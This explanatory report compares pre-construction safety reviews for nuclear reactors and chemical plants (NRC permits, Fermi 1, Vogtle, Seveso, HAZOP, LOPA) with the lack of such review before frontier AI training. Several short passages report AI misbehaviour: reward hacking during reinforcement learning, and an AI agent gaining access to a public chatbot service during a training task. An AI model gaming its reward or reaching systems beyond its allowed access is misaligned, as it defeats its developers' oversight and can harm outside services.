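# Design and Hazard Reviews Required Before High-Risk Technologies Are Built

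## What a review before building requires, and where it came from

A pre-construction review examines a written design and its hazards, and must be finished before building starts. In the United States, a company may not pour the foundations of a nuclear reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has approved a safety report that covers them. Companies generally don't need an outsider to approve a similar report before they start a large AI training run, the computation that produces or alters an AI model.

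In *Definition of Construction and LWA Process*, a set of NRC staff slides, Spencer and Oberson (2024) summarize the nuclear rule as a ban on constructing a reactor without NRC approval. The regulation itself, *License required; limited work authorization* in the eCFR, defines construction by listing physical acts. A company may clear the site, put up fences and excavate before it has any permit. Driving piles or placing concrete for a safety-related structure counts as construction and requires a construction permit (a regulator's permission to start building, separate from permission to operate) or one of a few equivalents. The narrowest equivalent is a limited work authorization, which allows foundation work before the full permit but still requires a safety analysis report on the part of the plant involved.

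No American rule of this kind stands at the start of AI training. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an overview that the law firm prepared with Cravath, Swaine & Moore, reports no single comprehensive federal law on the development or use of AI. Congress has several bills before it that would make audits and pre-deployment evaluations mandatory, but as of late November 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*, none had become law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When to start a run therefore remains the developer's choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently put off the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, and InfoCom's *Η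 OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays the company's statement that it took the decision independently of any security incident. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time.)

Regulators review designs before construction largely because changes are harder to make, and owners more likely to resist them, once money has been spent. An engineer can move a valve on a drawing in an afternoon, but moving it after the concrete is poured can take months, and an owner who has already paid has a strong reason to argue that the valve is fine where it is. The NRC's rules limit this pressure. A company that does early foundation work does it at its own risk, and when the NRC later prepares its environmental statement for the full permit, it cannot count the money already spent as a reason to grant it.

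### The parts of the duty

The duty to prepare for such a review has three parts: a design account, hazard identification and an accountable person.

A design account is a document that describes what the owner will build, how it works and which safety criteria it must meet. The criteria matter as much as the drawings, because without them a reviewer who understands a cooling system still can't decide whether it is good enough.

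Hazard identification is a systematic search of a design for the ways it could cause harm. Engineers go through the design piece by piece, so that the result doesn't depend on which dangers they happen to think of. European law on chemical plants explicitly requires hazard identification at larger sites. According to IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022), the operators of these sites must write a safety report showing that they have identified the major-accident hazards and taken the necessary measures.

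An accountable person is an identified individual who answers for the documents and for what people do under them. Laws are often less specific about this person than about the documents. The European directive, for instance, requires the safety report to name the organisations that helped prepare it, but an organisation's name doesn't identify the person who will have to explain a mistake.

Without a hold point, a company could do all of this and start building anyway. A hold point is a step that may not begin until a named person or body has given permission. For a limited work authorization, that person is the director of the NRC's reactor office, who may sign only after determining, among other things, that the applicant is technically qualified and that the work gives reasonable assurance of adequate protection to the public. Companies can also set hold points for themselves, but these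 are weaker because the company can lift them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage of development or use.

Permission also does little good if the builder then builds something else. Regulated industries therefore use change control, which requires someone to assess any departure from an approved design before the builder makes it.

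### Hazards, risks and two ways to write a rule

Engineers distinguish hazards from risks, and the difference affects when a law applies. A hazard is a condition or event that could cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of that harm. Chlorine in a storage tank is a hazard because a leak could poison people downwind, and the risk is greater if the tank is beside a school than in a desert. Engineers have to identify hazards before they can estimate the risk of each one.

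Legislators can base a duty on the hazard alone, without waiting for risk estimates. The European rules do this by quantity. They cover sites where dangerous substances may be present above certain thresholds, and they impose stricter duties on upper-tier sites than on lower-tier ones, according to the European Commission's report on 2019 to 2022. The nearest equivalent in AI is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Compute is a cruder trigger than tonnes of chlorine because chemists know what a tonne of chlorine does to people, while training computation gives only a rough indication of what a model will be able to do.

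A rule can be prescriptive or goal-setting. A prescriptive rule fixes a feature of the design, such as the minimum thickness of a tank wall, which an inspector can check with a gauge. A goal-setting rule fixes an outcome and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. The European directive, for example, requires the operator to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and to be able to prove to the authority at any time that it has done so. Prescriptive rules are easier to enforce, but they tie designs to the engineering of the time when the rules were written. AEI raises this objection to prescriptive rules for AI, which it says changes too fast for them to keep up. Goal-setting rules stay current longer, but they depend far more on the skill of whoever judges the operator's proof.

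The usual form of that proof is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on bringing safety cases to AI, notes that safety-critical industries developed the practice. It defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) would also have developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes designing and training it. This broader case is harder to write because the model doesn't exist before training, so the argument at that stage has to rest on the plan, the barriers around the computers, and experience with earlier models.

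OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

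In practice, regulators mix the two forms. The safety analysis report for a reactor's foundations is an argument that the applicant writes, but it must demonstrate compliance with the NRC's own technical requirements.

### Four rules that resemble it

A pre-construction review differs from other legal tools that deal with dangerous technology in when it applies and in what the authority looks at.

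Approval before sale concerns a finished product. In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and give the federal government power to block unsafe models. A power to block release is a form of approval before sale, because the developer has finished the training run by the time anyone decides. That timing does little damage with a medicine, because a drug harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse. But an AI model can cause trouble during training, too early for a check at the point of sale to catch it. InfoCom describes one such incident, in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task at OpenAI.

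An inspection before start-up checks whether what was built matches what was promised. One example in nuclear law is the combined licence, which lets a company build a reactor and later operate it under a single authorisation. Before the plant runs, the NRC must still find that it meets the acceptance criteria written into the licence. Congress added this provision in 1992, according to the amendment notes at Counsel Stack. An inspector at this stage can find a bad weld, but if the whole concept was unsound, the owner finds out only after spending billions.

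Environmental impact assessment is harder to distinguish from a design and hazard review, because it also happens before construction and produces a long report. The NRC's foundation rule keeps the two separate. An applicant submits a safety analysis report and a separate environmental report, and the NRC staff must issue a final environmental impact statement before the director can sign. The environmental documents deal mainly with how the project will affect land, water and wildlife if it goes to plan, though they can cover accidents too. The statement also has a different effect in American law. The agency must have it when it decides, but an unfavourable statement doesn't by itself forbid the project.

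Liability applies after harm has occurred. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which ELR's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* summarises, covers who pays for a nuclear accident and limits how much. Its financial conditions attach to reactor licences, including construction licences, so an applicant faces them at the same time as the safety rules, but they don't require an examination of the design. The prospect of a large bill may well make an owner more careful, but the limit weakens that incentive, and a company bankrupted by an accident can't pay.

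One current AI bill falls outside all four categories. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a proposed Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require laboratories to get a federal permit to work on "advanced" AI. This hold point would come before development, making it much closer to the reactor permit than to a check at release.

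### Aircraft, reactors and Seveso

In the United States, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of aviation safety, and in March 1927 its Aeronautics Branch issued the first type certificate, for a small biplane called the Buhl Airster. A type certificate approves a design, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove the design again for every aircraft it builds. A manufacturer has never needed the certificate to start building, because it must first show by flight test that the aircraft behaves as the calculations predict.

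Reactors came under the stricter rule early. A 1946 law had kept them in government hands. Congress opened the field to private companies when it passed the Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954, and the Act's original table of contents already lists a section 185 on construction permits (U.S. Congress, 1954). The country had no privately owned power reactors at the time, so the permit was not a response to an accident at one. Congress amended the section in 1992 and 2024, and it remains in force. *Limited work authorizations* (eCFR), part of the NRC's newer rules for commercial nuclear plants, likewise requires a company to get authorisation before it installs the foundations of structures that need a permit.

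The European rules grew out of an accident on 10 July 1976, when a reactor vessel at a chemical works north of Milan overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound, over the town of Seveso and its neighbours. The European Community adopted its first directive on major-accident hazards in 1982 and a second in 1996. According to IEEP, the second required operators to notify the authorities of a new site a reasonable period before construction or operation. The present version, Seveso III, dates from 2012, and according to EU Monitor, member states had until 31 May 2015 to write it into national law. It requires the operator of a new upper-tier site to submit its safety report a reasonable time before "construction or operation". The directive contains no counterpart to the American construction permit, and the "or" gives countries considerable room to decide whether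 the report must come before construction or only before operation.

### How developers make an AI model

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through several stages of training rather than writing them by hand.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. A program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this process an enormous number of times. Developers can track progress with perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The developer chooses the data, the size of the model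 and the amount of computation, but doesn't choose each ability and discovers many of them only by testing the trained model. A design account for a pretraining run can therefore describe the whole process but only some of what the resulting model will be like.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes reward hacking, in which agents complete tasks in unintended and often risky ways to earn a higher score. During RL, a model may already run code and use tools, so it can affect other computers if the barriers around it fail.

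A developer that drops a model doesn't necessarily have to start over, because several reinforcement learning (RL) runs can use the same pretrained base model. When OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of safety test results, it hoped to run further RL on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

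After training a model, a developer often uses it for its own work before releasing it to the public. This use is called internal deployment, whether or not a public release follows. OpenAI places it between research, where models run inside sandboxes (closed computing environments), and external deployment, where outside people and organisations get access. To release a model externally, a developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can later switch off the online service, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

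## How nuclear regulators decide whether construction may start

In the United States, section 185 of the Atomic Energy Act splits the licensing of a reactor into two decisions. The NRC first issues a construction permit if it finds the company's application acceptable. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2235*, once the plant is finished, the NRC decides whether the owner built it in line with the application "as amended" and whether it will operate that way. If both are true, the NRC must issue the operating licence unless someone shows good cause against it.

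The split suited the 1950s, when companies could not submit finished drawings for a kind of plant that nobody had built. But it means the NRC must decide how much of a design it needs to see before it allows construction to start.

### Where construction begins

Congress never defined "construction" in the act, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026. Where the hold point falls therefore depends on a regulation, the eCFR's *§ 50.10 License required; limited work authorization*, which counts it as construction to assemble anything from seven groups of structures and equipment in its final place. The groups include anything operators would rely on in an accident, anything whose failure could disable a safety system or force an emergency shutdown, and whatever the plant needs for security and fire protection.

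Making a component away from the site does not count as construction, so an owner may order a reactor vessel and have a factory forge it before the NRC has approved anything. The owner bears the financial risk, but part of the design may already be built when the agency decides.

The NRC adopted its present definition of construction in 2007, on the principle that it should cover all activities with a "reasonable nexus" to radiological safety or national security. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had written to ask the agency to let some early work go ahead without prior authorisation (Federal Register, 2007).

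The line affects how engineers lay out a plant. TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, with the reactor on one part of the site and the turbines and heat storage on another. Work on the non-nuclear part began in 2024, about two years before the NRC issued the permit, according to New Atlas' *US approves first next-gen nuclear reactor in a decade*. The separation also let the NRC largely confine its safety review to the reactor side, as Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) explains.

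A company that wants to lay foundations under a limited work authorization must also include a plan for repairing the site in its application. If the NRC later refuses the permit, the company has 18 months to finish the repairs.

### The preliminary safety analysis report

An applicant for a construction permit describes the proposed plant in a preliminary safety analysis report, and section 50.34(a) of the regulations sets the report's contents. The applicant first describes the site and the people who live around it. The preliminary design follows, starting with the principal design criteria, which are the basic requirements that the plant's safety features must meet. The regulation requires the materials, the general arrangement and "approximate dimensions", so the NRC doesn't expect final drawings.

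The applicant must also analyse accidents. In one required calculation, it assumes that a large quantity of radioactive material has escaped from the core into the containment building, and that the building leaks at the rate its designers expect. It then calculates the dose a person would receive during the worst two hours at the edge of the exclusion area, the land the owner controls. That dose may not exceed 25 rem, roughly eighty times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The same limit applies to someone at the outer edge of a wider, thinly populated zone for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The NRC uses 25 rem as a reference value for comparing designs with sites, and doesn't regard it as an acceptable dose for people living nearby.

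The report also covers the technical qualifications of the organisation that will build and run the plant, its quality assurance programme (the system of checks on design, purchasing and workmanship) and its preliminary emergency plans. The applicant must list every safety feature that still needs research, with a schedule for that research. TerraPower's application came to 14,000 pages, and the company's chief executive said it followed years of meetings with the NRC.

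Applicants have traditionally identified hazards by starting from a standard set of accidents in the NRC's review manual. The NRC's engineers wrote that set with large water-cooled reactors in mind, and the agency now concedes that the set is of limited use for other designs. For example, a list built around the loss of cooling water is not much help with a reactor that contains liquid sodium, which burns in air.

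TerraPower used a newer method, known as the Licensing Modernization Project. The applicant carries out a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates what could fail, how often, and what would follow. It uses the results to choose the accidents the plant must withstand and to classify equipment by its importance to safety. TerraPower's Kemmerer application was the first for a power reactor to be based fully on this approach, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. The method can find accidents that no standard list contains, but its results depend on failure rates, which are hard to estimate for a new type of reactor with few years of operation.

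### Permission for an unfinished design

Section 50.35 governs what the NRC has to conclude from all this. It allows a permit even when the applicant hasn't supplied all the technical information, as long as the agency can make four findings, which FindLaw reproduces:

- The applicant has described the proposed design, including its principal criteria and its major safety features.
- The missing information can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in the final safety analysis report.
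- The applicant has identified any safety features that need research, and will carry out a programme reasonably designed to resolve the questions about them.
- There is reasonable assurance that the answers will arrive by the latest completion date in the application, and that the plant can be built and operated at that location without undue risk to the public.

Suppose a company proposes a new kind of shutdown rod that nobody has tested at full temperature. The NRC can issue the construction permit before it knows whether the rod works, but it needs a description of the rod, a test programme that could show whether it works, and good reason to expect a satisfactory result before the plant is complete.

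A construction permit lets the owner build, but it doesn't approve the safety of any feature unless the owner asks for that and the NRC writes it into the permit. When the commissioners cleared Kemmerer in March 2026, they stressed that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower must still submit a final report that describes the plant as built, and the NRC must find that the final design gives reasonable assurance of safe operation.

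The rule makes practical sense because some questions about a first-of-a-kind plant take years of testing to answer, and if the agency required every answer before construction, the plant might never be built. It is better for an applicant to list the open questions, with a plan for researching them, than to pretend that none remain.

The weakness is the deadline, because safety questions may stay open until the end of construction, when the pressure from money already spent is greatest. The NRC's ban on counting such money applies to early foundation work, and section 50.35 contains no equivalent for the operating licence.

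### Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and manufacturers led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. The reactor, Fermi 1, was to be a fast breeder, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to produce more fuel than it consumed. Engineers had very little experience with fast breeders, and the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months earlier.

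The application went to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor. In June 1956, the AEC's advisory committee of reactor experts reported that it didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could operate at that site without danger to the public. It also doubted that the planned experiments would settle the question on the company's timetable. The AEC still issued a provisional permit in August, relying on research that had not yet been done.

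Trade unions with many members in the Detroit area challenged the permit, arguing that the act required a full safety finding before construction. A federal appeals court agreed in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in June 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that reasonable assurance was enough for a construction permit and that the AEC had to make its definitive safety finding only before operation. He also rejected the argument that the company's investment would sway the AEC, because the company knew it was building at its own risk and the Court would not presume that the AEC would neglect its duty.

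Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

Fermi 1 started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a loose zirconium plate at the bottom of the vessel blocked sodium flow to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous release reached the public. Repairs kept it out of service until 1970, and it closed permanently in 1972.

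The 1966 accident at Fermi 1 only loosely matches the committee's warning, though people often tell it as the story of an ignored warning. The committee had worried about whether the plant could contain a severe melt, in which molten fuel might collect and restart the chain reaction. The accident was much smaller. The builders had also added the plates late, as a safety measure, so no reviewer could have found the fault in the 1956 design. Fermi 1 is therefore only weak evidence against permits for unfinished designs. It is better evidence that someone has to examine late additions as carefully as the original drawings, even when the additions are meant to improve safety.

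Douglas's argument about momentum is harder to test on this case. The AEC did let the reactor operate, as he feared, but nobody can tell from one licence whether it did so because of the money already spent.

### One licence instead of two

By the 1980s utilities were complaining that they could finish a plant and then wait years for permission to run it. The NRC responded with *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989), the rule that created Part 52 of its regulations. Under Part 52 a reactor vendor can have the NRC certify a standard design, and a utility can then apply for a combined licence that refers to it. The NRC reviews the design before construction, and its check at the end is mostly a comparison of the plant with the certified design.

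The NRC makes that comparison using inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each entry lists a design commitment, a way to check it and the result required. For example, to check that a set of pipes will hold their design pressure, the pipes are filled with water and pressurised, and a report must conclude that the results meet the engineering code. The owner notifies the NRC as it completes each entry, and can't load fuel until the agency has made its finding on the full set.

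Vogtle 3 and 4, two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors in Georgia, went through the whole process. The NRC issued their combined licences in February 2012. Unit 3 had 398 ITAAC entries. The NRC made its finding on Unit 3 in August 2022 and on Unit 4 in July 2023.

Opponents have little opportunity to reopen the design at that stage. According to an NRC staff paper, the original rule limited the issues anyone could raise at a hearing after construction more strictly than the first proposal had. The rule also barred everyone, including the NRC, from changing the certified design unless safety or compliance required it. The paper acknowledged that this would block some improvements.

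#### Screening changes

Section 50.59 sets out which changes to a plant with an operating licence need the NRC's approval. The owner compares the proposed change with the final safety analysis report and answers eight questions, such as whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't cover. If every answer is no and the change doesn't alter the licence's technical specifications, the owner may go ahead, keeping a record of the change. Otherwise it must first apply for a licence amendment.

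Plants with a certified design follow a stricter version of 50.59 that already applies during construction. It divides the design information into tiers. The builder can change most of the detail in Tier 2 if the change passes tests much like those in 50.59. Tier 1 holds the features that the NRC certified, and departing from it requires both an exemption and a licence amendment. A builder with a Part 50 construction permit has more freedom because the permit didn't approve individual features.

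These rules delayed construction at Vogtle. In 2012 NRC inspectors found that the steel reinforcement in the base of Unit 3 departed from the certified design. The owner applied for an amendment, and the builders could not pour the first concrete for the reactor building until March 2013. To shorten such waits, the NRC let the company make some later changes at its own risk while an amendment was pending, if the staff had no objection.

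The NRC now says that some applications put more information in Tier 1 than necessary. In its 2026 proposal, it also says that some of the changes requested at Vogtle may not have been important to safety, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal would let builders make certain Tier 1 changes without an exemption. It would also let owners use numerical risk results to show that a change passes the "more than minimal" tests in 50.59 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

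Judging from Vogtle, early approval gives the builder certainty but reduces flexibility. The more of a design the regulator approves in advance, the more often the builder has to return for permission when a drawing turns out to be impractical. That tradeoff is reasonable for a feature that keeps the core cool, but not for a detail that somebody placed in the wrong tier.

### Britain and the US Energy Department

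Britain regulates construction in stages under a single licence. A company needs a nuclear site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) before it can install a reactor, and the licence carries 36 standard conditions. Condition 19 requires the company to have proper arrangements for controlling construction, and lets the ONR name stages that may not begin without its consent. Condition 20 covers changes to the design during construction. The ONR can therefore choose these hold points for each project, whereas American law fixes the main one in advance.

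A reactor vendor can also have its design examined through a voluntary process called Generic Design Assessment before anyone has committed to a site. The assessment of the reactor type used at Hinkley Point C, in Somerset, ended with a design acceptance in December 2012. The owner still needed the ONR's consent to pour the first structural concrete with a role in nuclear safety, and received it in March 2017.

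The US Energy Department regulates many of its own nuclear facilities, which contractors run outside the NRC's licensing system. Under its rule, 10 CFR part 830, the contractor for a new facility with any significant hazard must write a preliminary documented safety analysis. The department must approve this analysis before the contractor begins construction or buys materials and components. The limit on purchases covers equipment made off site, which the NRC's restrictions do not. However, the department can waive the restriction for limited early work. It is also the customer for the building, so it has its own reasons to want the work to start.

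### The rewrite since 2025

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also gave the agency 18 months to rewrite all its regulations. The order's preamble blames the regulator for the industry's decline, noting that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 and that only two have entered commercial operation since (Power Magazine, *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). This comparison doesn't account for other influences on the industry after 1978, including construction costs.

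Under a 2019 law, the NRC developed Part 53, a new licensing framework for any type of reactor, and affirmed it in March 2026. Applicants may choose it over Parts 50 and 52. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment central, while the older rules treat it as a supplement. But Part 53 changes little about construction permits. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 53.1333*, the NRC must still find that the applicant has described the design and its major safety features, and that any missing information can reasonably wait for the final report.

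The first major reactor rule completed under the order itself came in late 2026. It lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the Department of War. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify every difference between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the rule would weaken independent review. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC replied that it will still judge each design itself, and added wording stating that the safety standards are unchanged. The independence of these reviews will depend on whether NRC staff have time to question data that another department has already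 accepted.

In November the NRC published new rules for contested hearings, in which members of the public can oppose an application before a panel of judges. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes three tracks with strict deadlines. An ordinary application for a construction permit goes on the slowest track, which usually follows an 18-month schedule. The agency has narrowed the role of its advisory committee and proposed a separate framework, Part 57, for microreactors. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) lists two conditions an applicant would have to show it meets: an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, and the reactor holds no more than ten tonnes of nuclear fuel material.

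### How long a permit takes

Recent permits have come faster than older ones, though the published figures don't all measure the same thing. In December 2023, Kairos Power received a permit for Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt, a little over two years after applying. For TerraPower's Kemmerer project, the NRC reported a technical review of less than 18 months, nine months shorter than it had forecast. But the whole process took about two years, from TerraPower's application in March 2024, which the agency accepted for review that May, to the commissioners' vote on 4 March 2026.

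Two more permits followed in 2026. The NRC (2026) announced a permit for the Tennessee Valley Authority's small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review. In November it cleared Long Mott, a plant of four gas-cooled reactors planned for a Dow chemical site in Texas, a little over 19 months after Dow's subsidiary applied at the end of March 2025. The NRC's chairman said the agency had kept to its 18-month schedule.

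Dow hasn't decided whether to build Long Mott. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, after more design work. This order is close to ideal for a pre-construction review, because Dow can still cancel the project without abandoning a half-built plant.

None of the four projects has yet produced a working reactor, so nobody can say from experience whether the quicker reviews missed anything. The applicants had done a lot of work with the NRC beforehand, which saves time without doing harm, but the agency has also lost reviewers, which is harmful. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and warned that the remaining staff could eventually be asked to do more than they can.

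### Moving the starting line

The NRC has proposed, but not yet adopted, the change that would matter most for construction permits. Its July 2026 package would narrow the definition of construction to equipment that performs an important safety function and whose construction could affect that function. An owner could build the rest without a permit. The agency argues that if a component needs no special nuclear quality checks while workers build it, a nuclear regulator has nothing to approve in its construction. The NRC could still set requirements for how the owner operates that component later.

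The applicant would analyse its own design, decide which parts fall under the definition, and start building the others. The NRC encourages applicants to discuss their method beforehand but wouldn't require it. An applicant that misjudged a component could therefore build it before any reviewer had looked at it, and by the time anyone found the mistake, it would be expensive to fix.

A second provision would let companies that repeat a proven design start building parts of the plant as soon as the NRC accepted their application for review. They would do this under a general licence, which is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. The NRC must have approved the design for repeated use, an earlier plant of that design must have been authorised to operate, and the new site must fall within the site conditions that the approval assumed. The reactor vessel and the systems that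 cool and control the core would still have to wait for a full permit. This provision is easier to defend than the new definition, since the NRC would already have reviewed the design and overseen the construction of one such plant.

The NRC estimates that the whole package of 17 measures would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects to the general direction, and argues that the government is using the electricity demand of AI data centres to justify weakening safety rules. The NRC's chairman said in July that he wanted the commissioners to consider the final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, after the executive order's 18-month deadline.

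## How hazards are found in the design of a chemical plant

Chemical plants vary much more than American power reactors, most of which belong to two closely related types. An applicant for a reactor permit can therefore start from a standard list of accidents, but a list from a fertiliser works would be little help to engineers designing a nylon plant. Engineers instead search the drawings of each new chemical plant for its own hazards. They most often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which also looks for faults that would only make the plant hard to run.

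HAZOP came from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company. In 1963 a small team at ICI spent three days a week for about four months going through the design of a phenol plant line by line. The team found many problems the designers had missed, and ICI turned the method into a standard procedure.

### Going through the drawing

A HAZOP team usually has five to eight members. They include a leader who knows the method and preferably had no part in the design, the engineer who designed the process, a control engineer, and someone who will operate the plant or has operated a similar one. The team works from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows every vessel, pipe, valve and sensor.

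1. The leader divides the diagram into sections, called nodes. A section might be a single vessel, or a pipe with its pump and valves.
2. The designer explains what the section is for and its normal values, such as ten tonnes of water an hour at 20°C.
3. The team combines a guide word with a physical quantity to describe a deviation. The main guide words are "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than", and the usual quantities are flow, pressure and temperature. "Reverse" and "flow", for example, make the team ask what happens if liquid runs backwards through the pipe.
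4. The team looks for realistic causes of the deviation. If it finds none, it moves on.
5. For each cause, it works out the consequence as if no safeguard worked. Otherwise people tend to dismiss a serious accident because an alarm is supposed to prevent it.
6. The team lists the safeguards in the design and judges whether they are good enough.
7. If they aren't, or if nobody in the room knows, the team records an action with an owner and a date.

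The team then repeats this for every guide word, quantity and section, which can take weeks on a large plant. The repetition is tedious, but it makes the team consider how the plant could fail. Designers spend most of their time thinking about how a plant will work, and an arrow on a pipe encourages everyone to assume that the liquid will flow in that direction.

A HAZOP can't start until the diagram is nearly final, because the team can't examine how a valve might fail before the valve has been drawn. By then the company has chosen its chemistry and the size of its vessels, so a HAZOP tends to lead to additions such as an extra alarm or a non-return valve, and seldom to a less dangerous process. ICI dealt with this by holding simpler hazard studies earlier, while the basic choices were still open.

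### A reactor that loses its cooling

Consider an invented plant in which two liquids react in a stirred vessel and give off heat. Water flows through a jacket around the vessel to keep the contents at 80°C. A controller reads the temperature and opens or closes the water valve. The team takes the cooling-water line as its section, and part of its record might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action and owner |
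|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Controller fails and shuts the water valve | Contents overheat, the reaction speeds up and the vessel bursts | High-temperature alarm; relief valve | Confirm that the alarm has its own sensor (control engineer). Confirm that the relief valve is large enough for a runaway reaction (process engineer) |
| More flow | Water valve sticks open | Contents cool, unreacted liquid builds up and may react all at once when it warms | Low-temperature alarm | Write a procedure for restarting a cold reactor (operations manager) |
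| Reverse flow | Pump stops and water drains out of the jacket | Same as for no flow | Non-return valve | Add the valve to the inspection schedule (maintenance manager) |
| Higher temperature | Cooling-tower fans stop in hot weather | Same as for no flow, but slower | High-temperature alarm | Add a thermometer to the water supply (control engineer) |

Most engineers would have found the danger of losing the water without any formal method. The danger in the "more flow" row is less obvious because extra cooling sounds safe. If the vessel gets too cold, the reaction slows while the pumps keep adding liquid, and unreacted material builds up in the vessel. The guide word makes the team consider this case even if nobody was worried about it.

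A real record would name the person responsible for each action in the last column, because a task such as "Check the relief valve" is easy to forget when it is assigned to the whole project.

### Counting the layers of protection

The team now knows that two safeguards are meant to prevent a failed controller from bursting a vessel, but it may disagree about whether two are enough. Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) helps settle this with rough arithmetic. An analyst estimates how often the controller fails, then multiplies this frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

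All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the controller fails and shuts the water valve 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond properly to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The vessel then bursts with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or 1 in 10,000 a year. If the company's target for an accident this serious is 1 in 100,000 a year, the design needs a further tenfold reduction. One way to get it is an automatic trip, a device that stops the feed of liquid when the vessel gets too hot. If the trip fails no more than 1 time in 10, the result meets the target exactly.

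Multiplying like this is valid only if the safeguards are independent of each other and of the cause. Suppose the alarm and the controller share a temperature sensor, and the sensor sticks at 80°C. The controller lets the vessel overheat, and the alarm stays silent because it gets the same false reading. The operator has no alarm to respond to, so the original design has an accident frequency of 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is a hundred times the target. The new trip wouldn't help unless it had its own sensor.

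LOPA's results are only as accurate as the failure rates used, which analysts often take from general industry tables. A relief valve may fail 1 time in 100 if technicians test it on schedule, but after ten years without a test nobody knows how reliable it is. The calculation also covers only one cause at a time. If ten different causes could burst the same vessel, and each just meets the target, the vessel bursts ten times as often as the target allows. LOPA is therefore better at identifying a design that is a hundred times too dangerous than at distinguishing between two designs whose risks differ by a factor of two.

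### Waiting for the authority's conclusions

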